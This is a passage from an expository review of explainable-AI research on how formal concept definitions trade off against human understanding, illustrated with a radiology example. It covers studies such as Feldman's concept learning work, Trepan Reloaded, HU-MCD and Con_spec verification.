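With the shorter formulas, types II and III have the same length, although people find type II easier. People find types III, IV and V about equally hard, but their formulas differ in length. Formula length still identifies the easiest and hardest types, but it no longer matches difficulty exactly.

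Feldman's experiment covered 41 types of concept with three or four features. He showed 215 people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the number and shape of their nuclei. For each concept, participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study all the possible amoebas, divided into examples and non-examples. They then saw the same amoebas one at a time and said whether each was an example.

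People made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples of the concept. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance between concepts. Within the six families of concepts that Feldman tested, formula length explained between 37% and 98% of the variation, and he reports more unexplained variation for concepts with four features. The trend is strong but weaker than the "law" of direct proportion that Feldman claims in his abstract.

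The experiment tested people only on objects they had just seen, so some of them may have memorised the examples without finding a rule. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* describes most contemporary theories as based on stored exemplars. On a simple version of this view, a concept is hard if the objects most similar to its members are mostly non-members. Each object has three neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and the last column of the table tests this idea by giving the average number of them in the same category. This count correctly predicts that type I is easiest and type VI hardest, but it wrongly predicts that type II is harder than types III and IV. Feldman notes that earlier simulations had modelled the observed order, but only with many adjustable parameters.

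In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's finding an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended the approach to categories in a two-dimensional space, some highly irregular, and found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned them. Feldman left reconciling his result with prototypes to later work.

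Formula length also depends on the vocabulary. If people had a word for "exactly two of the features or none", the formula for the hard concept would have a length of 1. People who write explanations can always shorten them by defining new terms, but readers then have to learn those terms.

### What a new term costs the reader

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how defining new concepts affects the time people take to use an explanation. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, rules that use the condition "windy and cold, or snowing" twice can either spell it out both times or define it once as "bad weather" and use that name. Lage and colleagues expected the names to save time.

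Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a given recommendation, or decide whether altering one fact would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over any question. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
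|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more item in each line's output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Writing the concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. Naming the concepts also slowed people down, contrary to the hypothesis. Both effects were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of length were significant in only one setting after correction for multiple tests. According to the paper's text, this was the meal setting, but its p-values match the medicine setting. Repeating conditions had no significant effect.

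None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and suspect that any extra difficulty therefore made people slower rather than less accurate. Participants also rated explanations with more new concepts as harder to use. Lage and colleagues caution that the ratings may correlate with response times partly because people who finished faster earned more per hour.

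Participants had little chance to get used to a new concept because each question was about a different alien, and each name saved little reading because it appeared only twice in the rules. These results therefore don't count against using "bone spur" in an explanation for a radiologist, who learned the term years ago. They are more relevant to concepts that nobody has named yet, such as "the letter near the start" in Gemma, at least when people first encounter them.

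Participants in this study predicted a system's output after reading the rules that made up the whole system. The results therefore show how easily people can work with rules, and could help decide which functions the Standard Interpretable Model should assume a user can handle. They can't show whether an explanation extracted from a neural network helps people predict that network.

### General concepts in a decision tree

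An ontology can help choose terms that people may already know. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, assumed that people are more familiar with general concepts than with specific ones. They built a preference for general concepts into Trepan, an existing algorithm that explains a network by imitating it with a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. At each branch, Trepan chooses the question with the highest information gain, the one whose answer most reduces uncertainty about the network's output.

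Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies the information gain by a measure of how general the feature is:

IG′ = IG · log(n) / log(N)

N is the number of class expressions in the ontology, and n is the number that fall under the feature's own class, including the class itself and the empty class. In the small example ontology for loans, N is 13. "Gender" has "male" and "female" below it, so its n is 4 and its multiplier is 0.54. A class with only the empty class below it has an n of 2 and a multiplier of 0.27. Suppose a question about gender has an information gain of 0.20, and a question about a class with an n of 2 has a gain of 0.30. Trepan would choose the second question, but Trepan Reloaded would choose the one about gender, because 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.108 is more than 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.081.

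If a feature is missing from the ontology, its score is 0 and the tree cannot use it. One tree for loan decisions therefore excluded credit history and education, and its first split was on gender.

Confalonieri and colleagues tested both kinds of tree on 63 volunteers, of whom 34 saw trees about loans and 29 about heart disease. The volunteers classified cases, judged statements about which features could affect the outcome, and said what a person could change to get a different outcome.

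| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, Trepan | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge whether a feature matters | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a change that alters the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The volunteers also rated the ontology-based trees as easier to understand and felt more confident in their answers. For the first two tasks, the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of leaves and branches. So this study supports the ontology-based trees on both preference and people's ability to apply the explanation.

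The study provides less evidence that the concepts helped because they were general. The two methods produced trees with different features, partly because Trepan Reloaded drops any feature that the ontology lacks. People may find a question about gender easier than one about credit history for reasons unrelated to generality. The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Most already knew what a decision tree was, and 28 had a doctorate.

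All the tasks were about the tree, so nobody had to predict the network. For loans, the ontology-based trees agreed with the network on 92.6% of test cases and the ordinary ones on 92.8%. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the tree's disagreements with the network, someone who classifies cases with the accuracy in the table would match the network about 88% of the time with an ontology-based tree and 82% with an ordinary one. This rough estimate suggests that people would predict the network better with an ontology-based tree, despite its slightly lower agreement with the network.

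But because trees with and without credit history imitate the network almost equally well, neither tree shows whether the network uses credit history. A user could predict most of the network's decisions and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

### Choosing between lists of words

Concept induction also draws its terms from an ontology. In *Towards human-compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used the program ECII to describe the difference between two groups of photographs, and asked people to judge the descriptions. ECII produces logical expressions, which even specialists can misread. To make them easier for non-specialists, Widmer and colleagues reduced each expression to a list of its class names. Participants therefore judged only the vocabulary of the formal definitions, not their logical structure.

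Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, reused the design to compare ECII with GPT-4. They used 45 pairs of scene types, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs of each type. For each pair, ECII and GPT-4 each produced a list of seven concepts from the object labels alone, and a third list of seven came from three people who had looked at the photographs. Participants saw the photographs and two of the lists, and chose the list that better represented what the first group of photographs had and the second lacked. The analysis covered 265 participants, who each judged 15 pairs.

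Participants chose the human list over ECII's in 83% of comparisons and over GPT-4's in 69%. They chose GPT-4's list over ECII's in 63%. The earlier study found a similar preference for human lists over ECII's, at 87%, and found that people preferred ECII's lists to partly random ones.

Results differed greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. In the published results, GPT-4's list beat the human one for 8 of the 45 pairs, while ECII's beat GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4 did badly when it added something irrelevant, such as "public transport" for beauty salons. Barua and colleagues suggest that it added this term because the data contained labels such as "streetcar" and "tram".

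These results only show which explanations people preferred. For the bakeries, GPT-4 gave terms such as "bakery shop" and "pastry display", while ECII gave "basket", "bread", "cake", "ceiling", "floor", "person" and "wall". People probably preferred GPT-4's list because "ceiling" and "floor" would describe an office equally well. But looking for a ceiling might work just as well as using GPT-4's terms to separate new photographs of bakeries from photographs of apartment buildings taken from the street, though nobody tested this.

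A preference for names of scenes could also mislead researchers who use such lists to label neurons. In Dalal and colleagues' scene classifier, for example, GPT-4 gave the uninformative label "bedroom". Barua and colleagues' lists describe labelled photographs, so researchers can't tell from participants' choices which list would describe a network better. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to compare such concepts with a network's activations.

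### Image concepts designed for people

A concept that is a direction or region in activation space has no formula whose length we could count. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) lists as an open question why people can understand some directions and not others. One approach is to start with parts of images that people would recognise. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) take this approach with their method HU-MCD in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*.

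The method uses a segmentation program, the Segment Anything Model, to cut 400 training images of each class into regions such as a wheel or a patch of sky. The network then processes each region with the rest of the image masked. An algorithm groups the resulting activation vectors so that each group lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace, and this subspace is the formal definition of the concept. Unlike a concept activation vector, it can have several dimensions. Another subspace captures what the concepts leave out, so the contributions of all the subspaces add up exactly to the network's score for a class.

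To test whether people understand these concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example regions. Each group illustrated one concept, and participants had to choose the group the highlighted region belonged to. They also said which concepts they recognised and described each one in one or two words. The study compared HU-MCD with two earlier methods: ACE, which also uses image segments, and MCD, which finds subspaces without segmenting the images.

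| Method | Regions matched to the right concept | Concepts recognised | Concepts recognised and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Random guessing would match 20% of regions, and the researchers excluded participants who scored below that. With MCD, people recognised half of the concepts but matched less than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class were often so similar that people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. Asking people only whether they recognised a concept would not have revealed this.

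The matching task measures whether people can apply a concept, but they can do this by visual similarity. Someone could match one patch of fur to others without knowing what the network does with fur. HU-MCD also has an advantage because the segmentation program learned from outlines people drew. This is a sensible way to get understandable concepts, but it could miss concepts the network uses that don't follow the outlines of objects or their parts.

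Grobrügge and colleagues separately tested whether the concepts matter to the network. They removed concepts from images in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They also restored the concepts to hidden images in the same order. HU-MCD did better than both earlier methods. These results show that the network depends on the concepts, and another test shows that people can recognise them, but neither shows that people can use them to predict what the network will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues did test prediction, and their participants did only slightly better with labelled concepts than with example images.

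One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" consists of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the training photographs. Participants could easily match a new picture of a hand to this concept. Researchers could test whether participants understand the concept's role in the network by showing them a picture of a hand holding a lizard and asking whether the network will label it "tailed frog".

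## What does a more formal definition cost, and what does it buy?

The more formal a concept's definition is, the more it relies on explicit rules that a machine can check to determine what counts as an example, and people have to write those rules and keep them up to date. Suppose a radiology team wants to know whether a network that grades tumours relies on the concept "lesion with an irregular border". The radiologists can pick out such lesions in seconds, but they may need several meetings to agree on what makes a border irregular.

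### The work of making things explicit

Shipman and Marshall built interactive software and worked with its users. In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), they report that many of these programs required people to put their material into a formal structure, and that people often refused or found ways around it. They attribute this to users being unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit. The radiology team could run into every difficulty they describe.

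Formalising takes effort that does little for the task at hand. A radiologist can describe a lesion by dictating "ragged edge on the left". To enter that description in a database, they have to split it into parts and find the permitted category for each, which mostly helps people who search the database later. Some of the radiologist's knowledge is also tacit, so they can use it but can't state it. If pressed for a rule, they may give one they don't follow.

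People may also have to choose a structure too early. If the team starts with the categories "smooth" and "irregular", a border with gentle bulges doesn't clearly fit either, and adding a third category later means rechecking every lesion already labelled. Even a good structure may suit only one situation. Grading a tumour might require only a single yes or no, while a surgeon planning an operation wants to know where the border is ragged.

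Shipman and Marshall favour formalising in steps. The software accepts notes and sketches as they are, and people add structure once they see a use for it, sometimes prompted by the program. The radiologists could keep dictating while the software points out that "ragged" and "spiky" keep recurring and offers to make them a category. The software research lab Ink & Switch still follows a similar principle, which its *Tenfold* calls "formality on demand". *Tenfold* warns that requiring structure too soon can force people to enter bogus information. A radiologist faced with a compulsory field and a blurred scan might choose "smooth" just to move on, and formal concept analysis would then treat that entry as fact.

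This evidence comes from experience with particular programs, so it doesn't measure how much effort formality takes in general. It is also about people who had other work to do. A specialist whose job is to write an ontology will mind the effort less, but still has to get the radiologists to put their tacit knowledge into words.

### Why a richer language is slower to reason with

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) argues that the more a language can express, the harder it can be for a computer to work out what follows from statements in it. One reason is that an expressive language lets people leave details unspecified. "The border is smooth or irregular" doesn't settle which it is, so a program may have to consider both cases. Twenty such statements about different lesions allow about a million combinations.

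Two small languages for describing types of things illustrate the trade-off. The simpler one, FL⁻, has three ways of building descriptions. It can join descriptions with "and", require that everything in some relation to a thing be of a given type ("every friend is a doctor"), and require that at least one thing be in that relation ("has a friend"). The other language, FL, adds one more way, which is to restrict the relation itself, as in "every male friend is a doctor".

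In FL⁻, a program can decide whether one description covers another by matching their parts, in time that grows with the square of their length. In FL, matching is no longer enough. Suppose a patient fits both of these descriptions:

- Every scan that shows at least one large lesion is urgent.
- Every scan whose large lesions are all irregular is urgent.

All the patient's scans are therefore urgent. A scan that shows a large lesion is urgent by the first description. A scan without one is urgent by the second, because it has no large lesion that could fail to be irregular. Neither description gives this conclusion by itself, so the program has to establish that the two cases cover every scan. Levesque and Brachman prove that problems in ordinary propositional logic can be translated into FL, so a fast method for FL would also solve those problems quickly. Computer scientists strongly doubt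 that any method can. The earlier paper *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) describes the computation required as "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

Description logics show the same pattern on a larger scale. The table shows how reasoning time grows for the hardest inputs. The last two columns illustrate this growth for inputs of size 5 and 10 using simple formulas, not actual running times.

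| Logic | What it can express | Worst-case growth | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL | "And", "has at least one" | Polynomial, such as n² | 25 | 100 |
| ALC with general axioms | Also "or", "not" and "has only" | Exponential, such as 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 |
| SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2 | Also counting, chains of relations and more | Double exponential, such as 2^(2ⁿ) | About 4 billion | About 10³⁰⁸ |

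A general axiom can have any expression of the language on either side of ⊑. EL can express the radiologists' concept as Lesion ⊓ ∃hasBorder.Irregular, but it can't express "lesion with no irregular border", which needs negation.

How much worst-case reasoning time matters depends on how soon the answer is needed. Levesque and Brachman note that a mathematician with an open problem might let a program run for months, while a robot that has to know whether it is raining can't wait. They add that nobody seems able to say what an average case looks like, so it is hard to guarantee good average speed. In a reply, Doyle and Patil objected that languages restricted for speed can't define many of the concepts people need, and that worst-case time is a poor measure of how useful a system is. A team that checks its ontology overnight can tolerate an occasional slow answer, but slow answers add up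 in concept induction, which has to reason about every candidate expression.

Levesque and Brachman suggest combining a fast program for definitions with a general one for everything else, instead of naming one best language. They also want to know which kinds of incomplete information people handle easily. People seem to struggle with "or" in ordinary reading, such as a geography book. If so, some of the definitions that slow down a computer would also be hard for a radiologist to read.

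### Contradictions, comparisons and reuse

A formal definition lets a program find mistakes without looking at any examples. Levesque and Brachman describe two types of person, those with at least three young children and those with at most two children. A program can tell from the descriptions alone that nobody belongs to both. If a database lists someone under both types, at least one entry is wrong.

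A program can also compare definitions written by different people. It can derive from the form of the descriptions that "person with at least two children" covers "person with at least three male children". Suppose one hospital defines a suspicious lesion as any lesion with an irregular border, and another adds that it must be over a centimetre wide. The program can then derive, without comparing scans, that every lesion suspicious at the second hospital is also suspicious at the first. Definitions given as sets of examples can't be compared this way. When Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained two very different vectors for "rock" from two datasets, they could not tell from the vectors alone whether the word meant different things in the two datasets. But if radiologists at the two hospitals use "irregular" differently, the conclusion about lesions may be false even though the derivation is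 valid.

Reusing a condition also saves writing. Levesque and Brachman give the example of computer science students who take at least three graduate courses in engineering departments. Their description language states the condition on the courses once. A translation into first-order logic, a more expressive general-purpose language, has to repeat it for each of the three courses and add that no two of them are the same. Levesque and Brachman calculate that the sentence "There are a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way" would need about 10²² clauses in that style. So a restricted language can be easier for people to use as well as faster for computers, provided that it has a construction for what people want to say.

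### Checking a requirement on an image classifier

Formal definitions also let people state what a network should do in terms of concepts, and have a program check it. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a small logical language called Con_spec for this purpose. It has two kinds of basic statement, that the network predicts a certain class for an image and that one concept is stronger in the image than another. Authors combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For a classifier of animals and vehicles, one requirement is

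predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

One possible requirement is that whenever the network predicts "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. To define this comparison, someone has to supply a function for each concept that takes an image and returns the concept's strength. A network satisfies a requirement on a set of inputs B if the requirement is true of every input in B.

Mangal and colleagues took the strengths from CLIP, the model that scores how well a phrase matches a picture. They averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions per concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a concept vector q. The strength of the concept is the cosine similarity between q and the image's vector. The network under test, an image classifier called ResNet18, has its own activation space, so they fitted a map from one space to the other:

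z = Mw + d

Here w is ResNet18's activation vector just before its last layer, and M and d are chosen to make z as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images, z accounted for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors.

The photographs belonged to ten classes and had labels for 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training photographs had it. For each class, every relevant attribute had to be stronger than every irrelevant one, which gave 522 comparisons in total, 72 of them for trucks. Before verifying anything, Mangal and colleagues measured how often test photographs satisfied these comparisons. For trucks, the rates were consistently high for both CLIP's own vectors and the mapped ones, except in comparisons involving "text".

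Testing photographs one by one says nothing about new ones. For a guarantee, Mangal and colleagues gave a solver a whole region of the activation space and had it look for a counterexample, a vector w that the network classifies as a truck but for which ears are at least as strong as wheels. If the solver finds none, the requirement holds everywhere in the region. The search took at most a few seconds, because the last layer of ResNet18 is linear and the comparison reduces to a linear one:

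z · q_wheels > z · q_ears

Both vectors q have length 1, and the length of z cancels because it divides both sides.

Each region was a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each activation over a set of photographs. To see why the choice of box matters, suppose that w has two coordinates, the first for the strength of wheels and the second for the strength of ears, and that the network classifies every vector listed below as a truck.

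| Box | Photographs it is drawn around | Point with the worst result | Wheels minus ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 3), (7, 4) | (3, 4) | −1 |
| Small box | (3, 1), (4, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Small box | (5, 3), (7, 4) | (5, 4) | 1 |

The requirement holds for all four photographs and throughout both small boxes. It fails in the large box at (3, 4), a combination none of the photographs produces. With 512 coordinates, as in ResNet18, a box can contain many more such combinations.

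The results for trucks and cars follow this pattern. Boxes around all the photographs that the network assigned to a class contained violations. Boxes around only the correctly classified ones had smaller violations, and splitting each class into ten or eleven boxes by patterns of neuron activity reduced them further. The boxes with no violations had shrunk to a single point. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that properties hold only in small regions, and that many violations come from parts of a box that match no realistic image. They suggest checking requirements on each input while the model runs, which would avoid the problem with boxes but give up the guarantee about unseen inputs.

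Even a successful proof is sound only relative to the strengths that CLIP assigns. If CLIP assigns a high value for wheels to any picture that resembles a truck, the solver can prove that wheels > ears for pictures that show no wheels. The statistical check would not reveal this, because it used each photograph's class, not its attribute labels. Other vision-language models may have the same problem, since the three that Barbiero and colleagues tested mostly failed to order pictures by redness.

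The fitted map adds a second source of error. CLIP correctly classified one photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship, and so did CLIP's classifier when applied to the mapped vector. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the map loses information. It may also mean that the map works as intended, because the aim was to find out what ResNet18 encodes, and the mapped vector reproduced ResNet18's error.

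A network could satisfy a requirement like predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears while relying on the shape of the cab, which appears with wheels in every photograph. The requirement therefore doesn't ensure that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues describe it as doing so. Ruling out reliance on the cab would take an intervention on the network, as Freiesleben's second condition requires.

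### Letting a language model write the definition

Much of the work of writing a formal definition falls to experts, and researchers increasingly give this work to a language model. For example, GPT-4o wrote the attribute table that Xiong treated as the correct answer. The ImageNet100 table of Vemuri and colleagues, whose attributes came from GPT-3, has 70,000 cells, which would take a person about 97 hours at five seconds per cell.

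But if GPT-4o fills in the column "can fly", the definition changes, and an animal has the attribute when GPT-4o answers yes to a certain prompt. The derivation operators are still exact, but they operate on answers that nobody can explain. A different version of the model, or different wording in the prompt, could change which animals have the attribute. Dalal and colleagues make a similar point about neuron labels from vision-language models, which inherit the opacity of the model that produced them. An explanation method that uses such labels explains one network partly in terms of another that is no better understood.

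Formality offers some protection, because a program can check whether axioms are consistent no matter who wrote them, though it can't check whether they are true. Suppose a language model writes an axiom that every lesion with an irregular border is malignant. Some benign lesions also have irregular borders, but the axiom contradicts nothing else in the ontology, so a program would accept it and use it to derive further false statements. The program would detect the error only if someone recorded a benign lesion with an irregular border and the ontology also stated that no lesion is both benign and malignant.

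Both crosses and blanks can be wrong. A blank in the ImageNet100 table may mean only that GPT-3 omitted the feature as too minor.

People therefore still have to measure the quality of what the model wrote. For labels, they can compare the model's answers with those of experts, as Debole and colleagues did. They can check a table or ontology in the same way. The ImageNet100 table has about 1,800 crosses. If an expert checked 100 of them at random and found five errors, we would expect about 90 errors in total, but with such a small sample the true number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 200.

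Checking a draft takes less time than writing one, and for simple facts about animals, checking may be all an expert needs to do. For a concept like "irregular border", the hard part is deciding the unclear cases. A language model can fill in an answer for each, but the team would then be using the model's definition instead of its own.

### Choosing a definition for "irregular border"

The main kinds of definition demand different things from the people who write them.

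| Definition | What someone must supply | What they can check | Who can write it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Things the concept applies to, and things it does not | Whether a classifier trained on them agrees with new labels | Anyone who recognises the concept | A different concept fits the same examples |
| Attribute table | Objects, attributes and an answer for every pair | Which formal concepts and implications the table contains | People who can judge every attribute | A column is missing or a cross is wrong |
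| Ontology | Terms and axioms, and a way to link the terms to images | Contradictions, and what follows from the axioms | An expert in the subject together with someone trained in logic | The axioms are consistent but false, or the link to images is unreliable |
| Direction | Examples or word pairs, and access to the model's activations | Accuracy on new inputs, and the effect of moving activations along the direction | Someone who can open up the model | The direction reflects a correlated property or changes with the data |
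| Causal alignment | A person's scores, and inputs in which one concept changes while the others stay fixed | Whether other concepts affect the model's value, and whether it keeps the person's order | Researchers working with that person | Nobody can vary the concept on its own |

The radiology team should probably start with examples. Suppose two radiologists separately label 200 lesions. They agree that 70 have irregular borders and 100 do not, and they disagree about 30. They review the 30 together and notice that 24 have rounded bulges, which only one of them had counted as irregular. They agree on a rule that rounded bulges alone do not make a border irregular, and leave out the other six lesions. The rule is only one sentence, but they could write it only because they had seen from their disagreements where they needed it.

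The team then trains a concept activation vector on the 194 remaining lesions to find out whether the network encodes the concept. Large lesions may have irregular borders more often, so the negative examples should include large ones with smooth borders. The team should also test the vector on scans from another hospital. An attribute table would add little here, since labelling 200 lesions for twelve attributes would take 2,400 judgements, most of them irrelevant to the border.

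An ontology becomes worthwhile if several hospitals want to share the definition. The team might write that spiky borders are irregular and that no border with rounded bulges is. A program will then report a contradiction as soon as someone records a border that is spiky on one side and bulging on the other. The radiologists' sentence had allowed for this case with the word "alone", which the axiom leaves out. One repair is to record segments of the border separately and define an irregular border as one with at least one spiky segment:

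IrregularBorder ≡ Border ⊓ ∃hasSegment.Spiky

This stays within EL, so reasoning remains fast.

The team could also write requirements in Con_spec, for instance that the network never predicts the highest grade unless "irregular border" is stronger than "smooth border". Mangal and colleagues would not attempt a proof for a concept that the vision-language model represents poorly, and a model trained on general photographs may well represent "irregular border" poorly. But Con_spec allows any function to measure a concept's strength, so the team could use a classifier trained on its own labels. The guarantee would then depend on the radiologists' judgement and on how well the classifier had learned it.

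To test causal alignment, someone would have to edit images to create pairs of scans that differ only in the border. That work is easier to justify if doctors will correct the concept's value by hand and act on the new grade, because a value that also encoded the lesion's size would then mislead them.
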